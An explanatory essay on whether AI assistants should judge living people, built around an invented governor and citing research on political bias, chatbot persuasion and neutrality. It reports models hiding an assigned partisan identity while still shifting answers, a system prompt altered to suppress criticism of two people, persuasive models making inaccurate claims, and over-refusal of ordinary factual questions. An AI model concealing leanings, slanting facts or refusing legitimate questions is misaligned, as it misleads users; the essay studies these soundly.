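# Should a Language Model Hold Stable Opinions About Living People?

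## Questions about living people and the ways an assistant can answer

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that compose text piece by piece from patterns in large collections of writing. People often use them to ask about other people, such as whether a politician is honest, which president did best, or whether an executive deserves trust. Shortly before the US midterm elections, McQue reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) that about half of American adults use chatbots, millions turn to them for election information, and the chatbots sometimes recommend candidates. Caucus AI, a company that tracks how chatbots describe politicians, estimates that at least 16 million voters get election information from AI, according to The New York Times' *US politicians are trying to change what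 chatbots say about them* (2026).

Some questions about living people call for a factual claim, which evidence could show to be true or false. Others call for an evaluative opinion, a judgment that a person or their conduct is good or bad, which no record alone could prove. Anyone who designs or assesses an assistant must then consider separately whether the model is consistently disposed to judge a person well or badly, and whether the assistant should tell the user that judgment. A model may lean the same way in every test while the assistant declines to give a verdict, and another assistant may give a verdict that would be reversed if the next user asked in slightly different words.

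Governor Ann Calder is a politician invented for this example. She signed a housing law, and an ethics board fined her $12,000 for late disclosures. A lawsuit accuses her of bribery, but no court has decided it yet.

### What would settle the question

| Question about Calder | Kind of question | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Did the ethics board fine her? | Fact | The board's decision |
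| Did she keep her promises? | Judgment by a stated standard | A list of the promises and a rule for what counts as keeping one |
| Is she a good person? | Overall verdict | No record could; people weigh the same conduct differently |
| Where does she rank among the state's last five governors? | Ranking | An agreed measure, applied to all five |
| Did she file late to hide something? Is she a narcissist? | Guess about motive or mental health | Evidence of her state of mind, or a clinical examination |

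The same wording can ask different kinds of question. "Is Calder corrupt?" might ask whether a court has found that she committed bribery, whether late disclosures breach some standard of clean government, or what sort of person she is. The answer to the first question is no, answering the second requires a standard, and the third stays open no matter how much evidence is found. An assistant that gives a one-word answer chooses one of these readings without telling the user which.

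Rankings are especially easy to mistake for facts. Asked to rank the last five presidents on antisemitism, ChatGPT, Meta AI and Gemini put Donald Trump last. Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's attorney general, objected in a July 2025 press release from his office, *Attorney General Bailey Fights To Expose Big Tech Censorship Of President Trump*. He called the request a "straightforward historical question", pointed to the move of the US embassy to Jerusalem and to the Abraham Accords, and demanded internal records from four companies. The chatbots had instead cited the word "shylock" and the far-right commentator Nick Fuentes, according to JTA's *Missouri's top lawyer threatens tech companies after AI chatbots rank Trump low*. Evidence can establish each of these items, but not how much a diplomatic agreement weighs against a slur, which the request didn't specify.

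Assistants can also err in the opposite direction by treating a factual question as a request for opinion. The US government launched a chatbot on its America.gov site on September 29, 2026. When users asked about widespread fraud in the 2020 election, it replied that official federal assessments had found no fraud large enough to change the outcome, which contradicts President Trump. A day later, it answered the same question with "I do not provide political commentary or analysis of past elections", according to The Straits Times' *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026). That day it still corrected Trump's claim about record inflation, citing official price data. It was unclear whether anyone had changed the chatbot's settings.

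### Four replies to one question

Suppose a user asks, "Is Governor Calder honest?" The assistant can express a verdict: "No, an official who discloses late is not being honest with the public." It can withhold one: "I don't give verdicts on a politician's character, but I can go through her record." It can hedge, qualifying the verdict until little remains: "There may be some cause for concern, though late filing can be an oversight, the lawsuit is unresolved, and people understand honesty in different ways." Or it can attribute, reporting who has judged her and for what: "The state ethics board fined her $12,000 for late disclosures. The people suing her accuse her of bribery, and no court has ruled."

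Google's Gemini gave three of these replies to nearly the same question in February 2024, when users asked whether three leaders were fascists. It attributed the view of Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, to others, saying he had been accused of policies that some experts would term fascist. It hedged on Volodymyr Zelenskyy, Ukraine's president, calling the matter "complex and highly contested". It withheld an answer on Trump and sent the user to Google Search. Scroll.in's *'IT Act violation', says Union minister on Google AI tool's reply* describes the anger that followed in India, much of which came from seeing the three replies side by side.

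*Clash of Languages* (2026), a study of how a model's political neutrality shifts with the language of the prompt, grades hedging from 1 to 5. A 1 is a clear argument without caveats, a 2 has one minor caveat, and a 5 has so many qualifications that readers struggle to find a position. Mentioning that Calder's lawsuit is undecided is accurate and would add very little to an answer's hedging score. Hedging becomes evasive at around 4, where the caveats significantly weaken the argument.

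An answer that attributes every opinion to someone else can still be biased. OpenAI's method for measuring political bias counts it as a fault when a model presents political opinions as its own, and also when it covers perspectives selectively. An answer about Calder that quoted only the people suing her would avoid the first fault and commit the second. OpenAI also lists refusals that lack a valid reason, which matters for the withholding reply, since an assistant can decline to call Calder dishonest but should still tell the user about the $12,000 fine.

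### How a verdict comes about

The process starts with training, in which the model learns to predict the next word across a vast body of writing. If that writing often places Calder's name near the word "bribery", the model's text about her will tend to do the same, whatever the stories established. A software developer quoted by Scroll.in gave this explanation for the answer about Modi. For policy opinions, there is a measured link between training text and answers. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) classifies the stances in documents sampled from the training data of three open models and compares them with the models' answers on eight issues, such as migration and welfare. The two correlated at 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect match. The match already appeared in most base models, which have learned only to predict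 text, and it persisted through later training. Because this is a correlation and concerns policies, applying it to verdicts on named people is an inference, though a natural one.

Next the developer trains the model on sample dialogues, and then on pairs of answers with one marked as preferred. In these stages the model learns how firmly to judge and what to decline, and it can also pick up a political lean. For OLMo 3, one of the three models, Ceron and colleagues found 1.8 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one in the main training text, 6.3 in the sample dialogues and 4.5 in the preference data. However, fewer than 3 percent of the documents in the two later sets had any political leaning, so their ratios describe only a small part of that data.

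An assistant's answers also depend on its system prompt, the standing instructions that a company or developer places before the user's first message. In February 2025, users of X noticed that the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, had a new instruction to ignore sources that say Musk or Trump spread misinformation. Fortune (2025) reported that an xAI co-founder, Igor Babuschkin, confirmed the change, blamed an employee who had not asked for approval, and said that the company had reverted it. The instruction had changed what users would learn about two living people without any retraining. Outsiders noticed it because xAI leaves its system prompts open to review.

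Finally, many assistants search the web during the chat and base their answers partly on the pages they retrieve. Dustin Lloyd, a Democratic primary candidate for Missouri's legislature, found that a chatbot recommended his opponent, citing her focus on small businesses. He then published a question-and-answer page about himself on his campaign website, and when asked again, the chatbot favored him. Chance could explain part of the switch, since this was one candidate and one pair of answers. But Caucus AI also timed how long new text on Wikipedia took to reach a chatbot's answer, and it took about 12 minutes, according to The New York Times. A politician or an opponent can therefore write some of the evidence an assistant will use to judge that politician.

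These influences can combine in ways that nobody intended. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that Grok 4 looked up Musk's views before making political or social judgments, but not before answering a question about the best type of mango. Its system prompt contained no instruction to do this and called for sources from all parties. The most likely explanation, which the site credits to Willison, is that the model's training had linked Grok to xAI and xAI to Musk. xAI has since said that the searches have stopped. Models also usually choose among likely words partly by chance, so the same question can produce opposite answers on two tries.

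### Having a disposition and stating it

A disposition here is a tendency to judge someone well or badly that shows up across many prompts. Researchers can look for one without asking for a verdict. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) asked 19 models to "tell me about" each of 3,991 politically relevant people, living and dead, in as many of the six official UN languages as each model supported. In a fresh conversation, the same model then rated what the description's writer probably thought of the person, from very negative to very positive. The ratings differed systematically. American models prompted in English described Hong Kong opposition politicians more favorably than Chinese models prompted in Chinese did. Among American models, Gemini described people associated with progressive values more favorably than Grok did.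 The study is limited by its use of 2024 models and by having each model grade its own prose. Still, the result is a problem for any policy of withholding opinions, because a description that states no verdict can convey one through its content and tone.

A second way is to watch what a model chooses. Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which their choices show, and *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies the distinction to language models. *Utility Engineering* (2025) used many comparisons between outcomes to work out how GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, trades one good against another. The choices implied that it valued lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and lives in China above lives in the United States. The same model may deny any such preference when asked directly. Comparisons like these can elicit a ranking that would never appear in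 ordinary use, so they are better evidence of the model's disposition than of what users are likely to read.

Telling a model to hide a leaning does not remove it. In an experiment in *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), researchers instructed a model to answer questionnaire items as a Democrat or a Republican while hiding that identity. Mentions of the identity in the model's written reasoning fell from between 18 and 89 percent to zero, but its answers still shifted, with agreement rising over the baseline by 14.5 percentage points for the Democrat and 23.4 for the Republican. Because the researchers assigned these identities, the finding concerns concealment in general, not any opinion the model already had.

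Some apparent dispositions, however, come mostly from the prompt. *VIBE* (Chetvergov, Evseev and colleagues, 2026) scored how models' text portrays named targets, including political figures. The way the prompt framed the situation accounted for about 14 percent of the variation in scores, and the choice of model for about 1 percent. The paper presents the scores as measurements of text and makes no claim about inner emotions.

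An assistant could state a stable judgment of Calder, answering that she is untrustworthy however a user words the question, so the user can at least see the verdict and argue with it. It could also hold a stable judgment without stating it, declining to judge her while its summaries always dwell on the lawsuit and pass quickly over the housing law. Or its judgment could be unstable, so that one user reads "dishonest" and another, on the same evidence, reads "honest on the whole". An unstable judgment does most damage when the assistant states it confidently, because each user sees only one answer and can't tell that it was a matter of chance. A judgment is stable if it stays the same when the evidence is the same and only the wording, user, language, day or sampling differs. Researchers test for this by rewording and repeating the question. A model that describes a politician more favorably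 in one language than in another is unstable by this definition, even if it sounds confident in both.

Whether any of this counts as "holding" an opinion depends on what holding one requires. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) notes that philosophers have no universally accepted theory of belief. Representationalists look for an internal state that represents what is believed, while dispositionalists look at behavior. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that language agents have beliefs under theories that don't make conscious experience part of belief. Under a wider theory that also counts experience, a system without consciousness could still be a borderline case of belief.

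Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, test whether attributing beliefs to a model helps predict its behavior, leaving aside the metaphysics of belief. For each case, they gave a model 16 differently framed requests, including requests for probability estimates, yes-or-no decisions and bets. From some of the answers they inferred a single number between 0 and 1, the degree of belief, and used it to predict the rest. Their formula makes the log-odds of a "yes" a linear function of the log-odds of that number, so the number cannot encode arbitrary behavior. The method worked well for the most capable models, ranking pairs of held-out answers correctly roughly 80 to 95 percent of the time, and much less well for weaker ones. Every case had a true answer, such as whether a patient had kidney disease or which player in a game was the werewolf. The question "Is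 Calder a good governor?" has no true answer, but one could run the same kind of test on it. A model would hold an opinion of her, in this limited sense, if one inferred attitude predicted its answers across many framings.

### Why the living are different

A living person, unlike a ruler who died a century ago, can lose an election or a job over a harsh verdict, and the damage is worse when the verdict is based on invented facts. Before Scotland's parliamentary election in May 2026, researchers at the British think tank Demos found errors in more than a third of AI answers about the vote. The New York Times reported that several chatbots had made up candidates, nepotism accusations or financial scandals.

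Living people can also respond, either personally or through allies in office. Lloyd rewrote a website. Bailey sent letters to four companies on Trump's behalf. After Gemini's answer about Modi, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, an Indian minister, alleged violations of the country's information technology rules and criminal code. A person can also sue, and the outcome may depend largely on whether the assistant made a factual claim or expressed an opinion.

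Living people's circumstances also change, while a model's training text ends at a fixed date. The earliest chatbots relied on that text alone, so many of their answers about the news were out of date almost immediately. Web search fixes this only when the assistant searches and finds the right page. Suppose the training text ends in January and a court rejects the bribery claim against Calder in March. In June, an assistant that answers from training alone will still describe the accusation as open.

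## Whether to state a judgment at all

A developer whose model judges Calder consistently still has to decide whether the assistant should tell users its judgment. That depends partly on how much assistants change people's minds, which researchers have measured in several large experiments since 2024, and partly on what an adviser owes to the person asking and the person being discussed.

### The case for withholding

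A columnist who calls Calder dishonest reaches one newspaper's readers, who can easily find another columnist who disagrees, but an assistant with a stable verdict gives it to everybody who asks. Separate advisers make different mistakes, which partly cancel out, whereas a single model repeats the same mistake in every conversation. Defenders of candor can answer that an assistant's silence affects just as many people. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) argues that declining to take a position implicitly favors the stronger side. If Calder has the larger advertising budget, an assistant that avoids the subject of her honesty leaves voters to rely on her advertisements. This is a good reason to tell users about the fine but a weaker reason to add a verdict, since the facts alone would correct the advertisements.

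Newspaper editors are unelected, like the assistant and the company that trained it, and democracies benefit when editors criticize officials. But an editor can explain how she came to her opinions, while a company may give its model a political lean without meaning to. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) asked three model families questions from a US election survey, before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The models' answers were mostly near the political center before that training, and all three families were close to the average strong Democrat afterwards. Ceron and colleagues traced much of the match between training text and answers to an earlier stage of training, so the source of the lean is unsettled, but neither result suggests that anyone chose it.

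Forming an opinion of a politician is also the user's own business. Fisher and colleagues defend neutrality as an ideal, citing respect for people's autonomy and the difficulty of knowing which view is best when reasonable people disagree. But someone who asks a well-informed friend about Calder isn't asking the friend to decide for them. Advice threatens autonomy when people stop thinking once they have it, or when they can't tell the adviser's opinion from the facts. Experiments could measure how often that happens with assistants.

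An assistant that serves everyone might keep its political views to itself, as judges and civil servants do at work, but that would still leave room for some judgments about people. Judges rule on the conduct of named people every day, after hearing both sides, under a published standard, and with reasons that a higher court can review. They go no further than the case requires. An assistant that followed their example would tell users that Calder's late filings broke the disclosure rules, but would not say whether Calder deserves re-election. Civil servants are a better argument for silence, but they hold back only in public and give frank assessments in private to the ministers they serve. An assistant's position is both private and public, because each conversation is private but there are millions of them.

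### How much a conversation changes minds

The argument from scale depends on assistants having some influence, and the best-known evidence for that influence comes from models that researchers instructed to persuade. In a study by Hause Lin and colleagues, published in *Nature* in December 2025, 2,306 US citizens rated their preference between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump on a 100-point scale, exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot arguing for one of them, and rated the candidates again. According to Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, likely Trump voters shifted 3.9 points toward Harris after talking to the chatbot that favored her, while the pro-Trump chatbot shifted likely Harris voters by only 1.51 points. The researchers ran similar experiments in Canada, with 1,530 people, and in Poland, with 2,118, and there opposition voters moved by about 10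 points.

About a third of the effect remained a month later, according to Vargiu and Nai's *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (2025). David Rand, a senior author of the study, described the US shift in Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* as "not a huge effect", though larger than campaign advertisements usually achieve. Participants knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them, according to the press release in Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). The setting was therefore unlike ordinary use, but open advocacy worked on people who were expecting it.

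*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, later published in *Science*) examined what makes chatbots persuasive, in a study of 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement before and after a conversation of about seven turns, and the researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. A model told only to be as persuasive as it could moved people 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and one told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved them 10.6 points. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and prompt would move people 15.9 points on average, and 26.5 points if they had disagreed at the start. They also estimated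 that nearly 30 percent of its factual claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16 percent in the average condition. The results mostly concern policies, because the researchers removed topics about individual people from those they drew from the polling company YouGov.

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) assigned 299 Democrats and Republicans to one of three versions of GPT-3.5: one instructed to be liberal, one instructed to be conservative, and one neutral. They did not tell participants that the model might be biased. In one task, participants played a mayor dividing a budget among education, welfare, public safety and veterans. After talking to the conservative model, Democrats cut education's share by 5.7 percentage points on average and raised veterans' share by 5.5. Republicans who talked to the liberal model raised education's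 share by 5.0 points and cut public safety's by 6.6. About 54 percent of participants with a biased model recognized the bias, but the researchers found no sign that recognizing it protected them. That comparison was not randomized and the groups were small, so the evidence is weak, but it does not support the expectation that users who notice a slant will discount it.

The neutral version in the same experiment declined to take a stance on 76 percent of the items in a political questionnaire. Yet it shifted both Democrats and Republicans toward the liberal position on obscure topics that liberals usually support, such as multifamily housing. Information can, and sometimes should, change people's opinions even when the model states no judgment.

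All of these models had instructions to argue or to lean. An assistant that answers a question about Calder in its usual way has no such instructions, so two other experiments bear more directly on it. In *Hidden Persuaders*, Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024) recruited 935 registered US voters, 695 of whom discussed the policies of Joe Biden and Donald Trump with Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 or GPT-4 Turbo for five exchanges. Before and after the conversation, participants divided 100 percent between the two candidates according to their leaning. Biden's margin in the sample grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percent. Nearly 20 percent of the initial Trump supporters became less supportive of him, and 24 percent of the neutral participants moved to Biden. The researchers did not ask the models to persuade anyone, but *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) reports that the models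 were asked to include their "own subjective thoughts". This makes the experiment the nearest test of an assistant that states its view.

Aldahoul and colleagues found a different result when they had 1,523 Americans talk to models for three minutes at a time about proposals on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. For each topic, they picked the models whose measured positions were furthest left and right. They told some models to argue for their side and others only to stay on topic and behave naturally. Telling a model to argue raised its effect by 10.6 percentage points compared with natural conversation. The natural conversations had no detectable effect. The estimate was −0.2 points, with an uncertainty range that excluded even the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance to treat as meaningful.

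The two results are consistent if stating a view influences people, since Potter's models offered their thoughts and Aldahoul's natural models were not instructed to. But one study was about candidates and the other about policies, and they used different models and measured different outcomes. A developer would need to compare the same facts about a living politician with and without a verdict at the end, which neither study did.

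Conversations in a survey also happen because a researcher arranges them. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and had 3,160 people use it for everyday tasks. For one group, the chatbot added arguments against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the topic came up naturally. After eight weeks, this group's attitudes had shifted by 0.034 standard deviations. A single openly persuasive conversation shifted another group's attitudes by 0.36, about ten times as much. Four in ten people in the first group never encountered the arguments because the topic never came up.

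Velez and colleagues also cite Anthropic's analysis of US conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026. About 0.51 percent concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01 percent asked for a voting recommendation. Such requests are rare, though a hundred million conversations would still include about ten thousand of them. The argument from scale is therefore strongest in a narrow set of cases. A passing remark about Calder in a conversation about mortgages would probably change very little. But a user who asks whether Calder is honest has started the kind of conversation in which chatbots have proved persuasive, and a long, one-sided case against her could move that user several points.

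### The case for candor

Evasive answers can mislead. If a user asks whether Calder is honest and the assistant replies that people see the matter differently, the user may conclude that the evidence is evenly balanced, or that there is none. An indirect reply can also suggest a view by accident. In an example from Fisher and colleagues, someone asks what share of a budget should go to schools, and an assistant that answers with the current share, 30 percent, may appear to endorse it. Supporters of withholding can reply that these answers mislead because they are vague, and that an assistant that declines to judge Calder but reports the fine misleads nobody.

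A model that withholds its view can also reveal it through the facts it chooses. Potter and colleagues asked 18 models about the good and bad effects of Biden's and Trump's policies on 45 topics. The models declined 35.6 percent of the questions about harm from Biden's policies and 16.9 percent of those about harm from Trump's. They wrote an average of 170 words on the benefits of Biden's policies and 147 on the benefits of Trump's. In the budget experiment by Fisher and colleagues, the partisan models used much the same persuasion techniques as the neutral one but emphasized different things, such as the safety of citizens or a fairer society.

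The better remedy for a slanted summary is to choose its facts more fairly. Supporters of candor conclude that the assistant may as well state the view it is already conveying, but adding a verdict leaves the summary just as slanted and gives the user both. The experiment by Aldahoul and colleagues also suggests that a measurable lean in a model's answers need not sway the people who talk to it, at least over three minutes, while explicit argument does.

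A user can dispute a view that the model states. Someone who reads "Calder is not honest, because an honest official discloses on time" can object that busy people miss deadlines. A judgment hidden in the selection of facts gives the user nothing to object to. Even when the view is stated, though, the user may be outmatched. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one version of GPT-4o to argue from information, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation on average, and only 62 percent of its claims were accurate. Few people could check 25 claims about a governor during a chat. This is a stronger objection to long briefs than to short judgments, because a single verdict with a single stated standard is easy to contest.

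People ask because they want an assessment. A saver deciding whether to trust an executive has to turn a list of facts into a decision, and may want help doing so. How many users want an opinion seems to depend on the task. In a 2024 experiment by Fisher and colleagues, about 6 percent of participants asked for the model's opinion when learning about an unfamiliar topic, compared with 48 percent when dividing a budget. But demand is an unreliable guide to whether a model should give its opinion, because people also prefer models that reinforce what they already think. An assistant can often meet the need by applying the user's standard. It could tell a user who regards any late disclosure as dishonest that Calder fails that test, and tell another who cares only about deliberate concealment that the record doesn't show why she filed late.

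These arguments strongly support giving facts and reasons plainly, but they give less support to an overall verdict on Calder's character, because a clear account of her record addresses most of the complaints about evasion.

### Neutrality as a matter of degree

Withholding a verdict does not make an assistant neutral. In their paper on neutrality, Fisher and colleagues argue that true neutrality is impossible. The political spectrum has no neutral point, since a moderate view is also a political position, and neutrality itself promotes certain values, such as tolerance. No one can fully verify neutrality either, because the consequences of an answer are uncertain and the intentions behind it are hard to establish. Training also introduces biases, and even a model that is neutral on average can give a slanted answer by chance.

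The authors borrow the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and propose eight ways to approximate it. These belong to three levels: the output (a single answer), the system (the pattern across all of one assistant's answers), and the ecosystem (all the assistants in use). The table applies each to a question about Calder's honesty.

| Level | Technique | What happens when users ask about Calder | Main cost |
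|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Refusal | The assistant declines to answer | The user learns nothing |
| Output | Avoidance | It explains what the ethics board does | The reply may confuse, or hint at a view |
| Output | Reasonable pluralism | It sets out every reasonable view of her honesty | Long answers, and weak views may look as good as strong ones |
| Output | Output transparency | It gives a verdict and labels the verdict's lean | The verdict can still influence the user |
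| System | Uniform neutrality | It gives the same answer whoever is asking | It can't adapt to what a user needs |
| System | Reflective neutrality | It mirrors each user's own leaning | It reinforces what users already believe |
| System | System transparency | The developer publishes the model's measured biases | The biases remain |
| Ecosystem | Neutrality through diversity | Users choose among assistants that lean different ways | Contradictory answers, and room for unsafe systems |

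A developer can't adopt all eight, since an assistant that mirrors each user will not give everyone the same answer. Answers that each look impartial can also show a bias when taken together. For example, a single refusal to criticize Biden's policy on a topic looks impartial, but Potter's 18 models refused such requests twice as often as the equivalent requests about Trump.

Uniform neutrality needs some care when applied to people, because two politicians with different records may deserve different assessments. Fisher and colleagues extend it to the person being asked about, and suggest that an assistant should express similar sentiment when users ask how it feels about Trump and about Obama. The assistant can instead apply the same standard to everyone. If it spoke equally warmly of Calder and of a governor in prison for bribery, it would be applying a gentler standard to the governor.

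Neutrality through diversity offers an answer to the worry about scale, because one assistant's verdict on Calder would matter less if others disagreed with it. For now, the disagreement is limited. When Aldahoul and colleagues placed 41 models on a scale built from the survey answers of 60,000 Americans, all of them were on the Democratic side. A user who compared several assistants might mistake their agreement for independent confirmation when it partly reflects a shared political lean.

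### An answer that both sides find fair

Jonathan Stray, a senior scientist at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, proposes a way to measure whether an answer is neutral. Stray first rejects a simpler rule, that an assistant should never change anyone's mind. Developers could train a model to have no effect on voting intentions, but that model would counteract good reasons for changing a vote as well as bad ones, and might hide information or lie to keep users' views the same. If a court convicted Calder tomorrow, some of her supporters ought to reconsider, and an assistant that prevented this would serve them badly.

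Stray's alternative, maximum equal approval, adapts Wikipedia's policy of writing from a neutral point of view. Researchers would show an answer to people on each side of a controversy and ask, "does it fairly represent your view, among others?" They would not ask whether people agree with the answer or would have written it that way. The best answer has the highest approval that all sides can give at once. One way to formalize this is to choose the answer with the highest approval rate on the side that approves of it least.

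Imagine two drafts that respond to the question "Is Governor Calder honest?"

The first reads: "No. The ethics board fined her $12,000 for late disclosures, and she faces a bribery lawsuit. Supporters call the late filing an oversight, but an honest official files on time."

The second reads: "The ethics board fined her $12,000 for late disclosures. Critics argue that voters needed that information on time, and they point to a bribery lawsuit, which no court has decided. Supporters regard the late filing as an oversight and think voters can learn more about her from the housing law she signed."

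Suppose researchers show both drafts to 400 critics and 400 supporters of Calder, with these invented results:

| Draft | Critics who approve | Supporters who approve | Average | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90% | 40% | 65% | 40% |
| Second | 57% | 55% | 56% | 55% |

The first draft has the higher average because critics like it so much. The second wins by Stray's test because it has the highest level of approval that both sides reach, 55 percent. Its two-point gap between the sides is not a concern, since with 400 people on each side, chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to about seven points. The first draft's 50-point gap is far larger than that.

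The test allows verdicts. A third draft could end with a judgment and still win if supporters felt it put their case well. The test also gives some protection against convenient omissions, since a draft that left out the fine might please supporters but would lose the critics' approval. Stray warns that on bitter topics even the best answer might win only 20 percent approval from each side, because partisans tend to see careful, balanced reporting as hostile.

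For questions about living people, the method has a gap because it consults the sides in a debate, and Calder herself is not a side. Both camps might approve of an answer that repeated a false story about her, if both believed it. Stray expects approval to favor accurate answers as long as the participants value accuracy, but one person's reputation needs firmer protection, so only accurate drafts should go to a vote. Someone also has to decide which groups count. Stray would include positions that many people hold or that affect many people, and thinks three to five groups may be the practical limit. Campaigners could try to make a fringe view look popular to get it included. Since nobody can run a survey for every question, Stray suggests training a model to predict each side's approval, but that model would make some errors of its own.

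### Rules between silence and a verdict

An assistant could judge people's acts but not their character. It would tell users that Calder failed in a duty to voters when she filed late, but would not call her dishonest. The judgment of her act stays close to the evidence, whereas calling her dishonest is also a claim about how she behaves on occasions that nobody has recorded. The rule is easy to abuse, because the choice of acts can amount to a verdict on the person. Five critical judgments about Calder's filings and none about her housing law would make the assistant's opinion of her clear to most readers. The rule may not reduce the assistant's influence either. Vargiu and Nai report that the chatbots in Lin's experiments were more persuasive when they discussed a candidate's policies than when they discussed personality. Policies are not quite the same as acts, but the finding suggests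 that the rule's main benefit is accuracy, and that users may well find a judgment of Calder's conduct more convincing than a judgment of her character.

A stricter rule would let the assistant judge only where the evidence is strong and informed people of different politics agree. The assistant could then condemn an official who admitted stealing from a disaster fund, but it could not give a verdict on Calder's honesty, because her critics and supporters accept the same record and differ over what it means. Stray similarly says that where there is no real debate, a question is not controversial and has a reasonable consensus answer. The rule depends on who counts as informed, and experts may agree because they share a political outlook. Partisans can also deliberately break up a consensus by disputing what is clear.

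Cautious assistants may avoid answering directly even where the rule permits it. Fisher and colleagues asked models for their opinion of statements from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the researchers thought deserved a direct reply. GPT-4o replied directly 64.6 percent of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several viewpoints in 68.8 percent of its answers. Both are 2024 models, and they often treated rights that almost every government has endorsed as open political disputes.

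The assistant could also judge only when asked. Users lose very little under this rule, and some evidence supports it. In the field experiment by Velez and colleagues, unrequested arguments barely changed anyone's mind, but the people who received them rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. However, the rule doesn't cover what the assistant should tell a user who does ask, and it is not always clear whether a user is asking for a judgment. "Is Calder honest?" may be a request for a verdict or for her record. The assistant can begin with the record and let the user decide whether to go further.

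A developer can combine these rules. An assistant that followed all of them might answer a direct question this way: "The ethics board found that Calder filed her disclosures late. Officials owe voters that information on time, so this was a failure of duty. Whether it was dishonest depends on why she filed late, and the record doesn't show that." Here the assistant judges one act by a stated standard that Calder's supporters could probably accept, and it identifies the missing fact needed to judge her honesty. The reply would disappoint a user who wanted a yes or a no, but it would stay the same if the user's politics were different, whereas a yes or a no might change.

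### Heads of state, executives, singers and private citizens

How much an assistant should say also depends on the person's power, the quality of the public record, and what the user needs to decide.

A president has power over many of the people asking and leaves a long record of decisions, so users have a strong claim to frank judgments of what the president has done. But an overall verdict is riskier for a president than for anyone else, because it comes close to a voting recommendation, opinion divides along party lines, and huge numbers of people may ask. A model should perhaps judge a president's particular acts bluntly and leave the overall judgment to the voter.

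An executive can affect employees, customers and investors without facing an election. The company holds much of the evidence and has an interest in what becomes public. People who ask about an executive usually have a decision to make, such as whether to buy shares or accept a job, and an assistant can judge the executive on what matters to that decision. It can tell a job applicant that the chief executive promised no layoffs and then cut a tenth of the staff, and that this is a reason to doubt the next promise. The applicant doesn't need to know whether the executive is a good person. Stray's test is harder to use here because the public isn't divided into parties, although employees and investors might serve as the sides for some questions.

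Users often want an opinion of a singer's work, and an assistant that calls the latest album weaker than the one before does little harm. Judging the singer's character is harder to justify, because the available evidence is often gossip and few users have a decision that depends on the answer. Such a judgment is unlikely to sway an election, but it can still damage the singer, so it offers less benefit than a judgment of a politician and carries nearly as much risk. If a court has found that the singer assaulted someone, the assistant can report the finding and call the assault wrong.

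A private citizen has little public record and no platform to reply from, and a harsh answer might reach an employer or a neighbor. When a stranger asks whether such a person is trustworthy, the assistant should normally withhold a verdict. Withholding one is less helpful when users ask about people they deal with themselves, such as a landlord who has kept a deposit, because these users supply the evidence and need advice. The assistant can judge the act on the facts given. If the apartment was clean and the lease required the landlord to return the deposit, keeping it was unfair. The assistant should add that it has heard only one side, and it has no grounds for calling the landlord a crook.

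## What AI companies tell their models to do

Once a developer has decided how an assistant should answer questions about people like Calder, it has to write instructions that can guide the model. OpenAI does this in the Model Spec, a long public document on how its models should behave. Anthropic has a constitution, which sets out how Claude should act and why, and it also publishes the system prompts for its Claude apps. A document such as the Model Spec takes effect mainly through training, whereas the model receives a system prompt in every conversation, so a company can change the prompt overnight. xAI also publishes Grok's system prompts, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reported that Microsoft released a rulebook in September 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic both directly address opinions about politicians, and their instructions differ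 on some points.

All of these texts describe how companies intend their models to behave. OpenAI acknowledged in October 2025, and again a year later, that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec. Readers can learn from a clause what the company would count as a mistake, but only by testing the models can anyone find out how often they make it.

### Which instruction wins

The October 27 version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) ranks every instruction by its authority. Root rules come first, and nobody can override them in a conversation. System rules, which only OpenAI can set, come next, followed by instructions from developers who build products on the models, users' instructions, and finally guidelines. Only an explicit instruction can override a user-level rule, but context alone can override a guideline. For example, a model asked to talk like a realistic pirate may swear even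 if nobody mentioned swearing.

Most of the rules that matter for Calder are in the two lowest ranks. The rules against lying and flattery are user-level defaults. The rule that no topic is off limits is only a guideline, so a bank's customer service bot could decline to discuss Calder just because politics is irrelevant in that setting.

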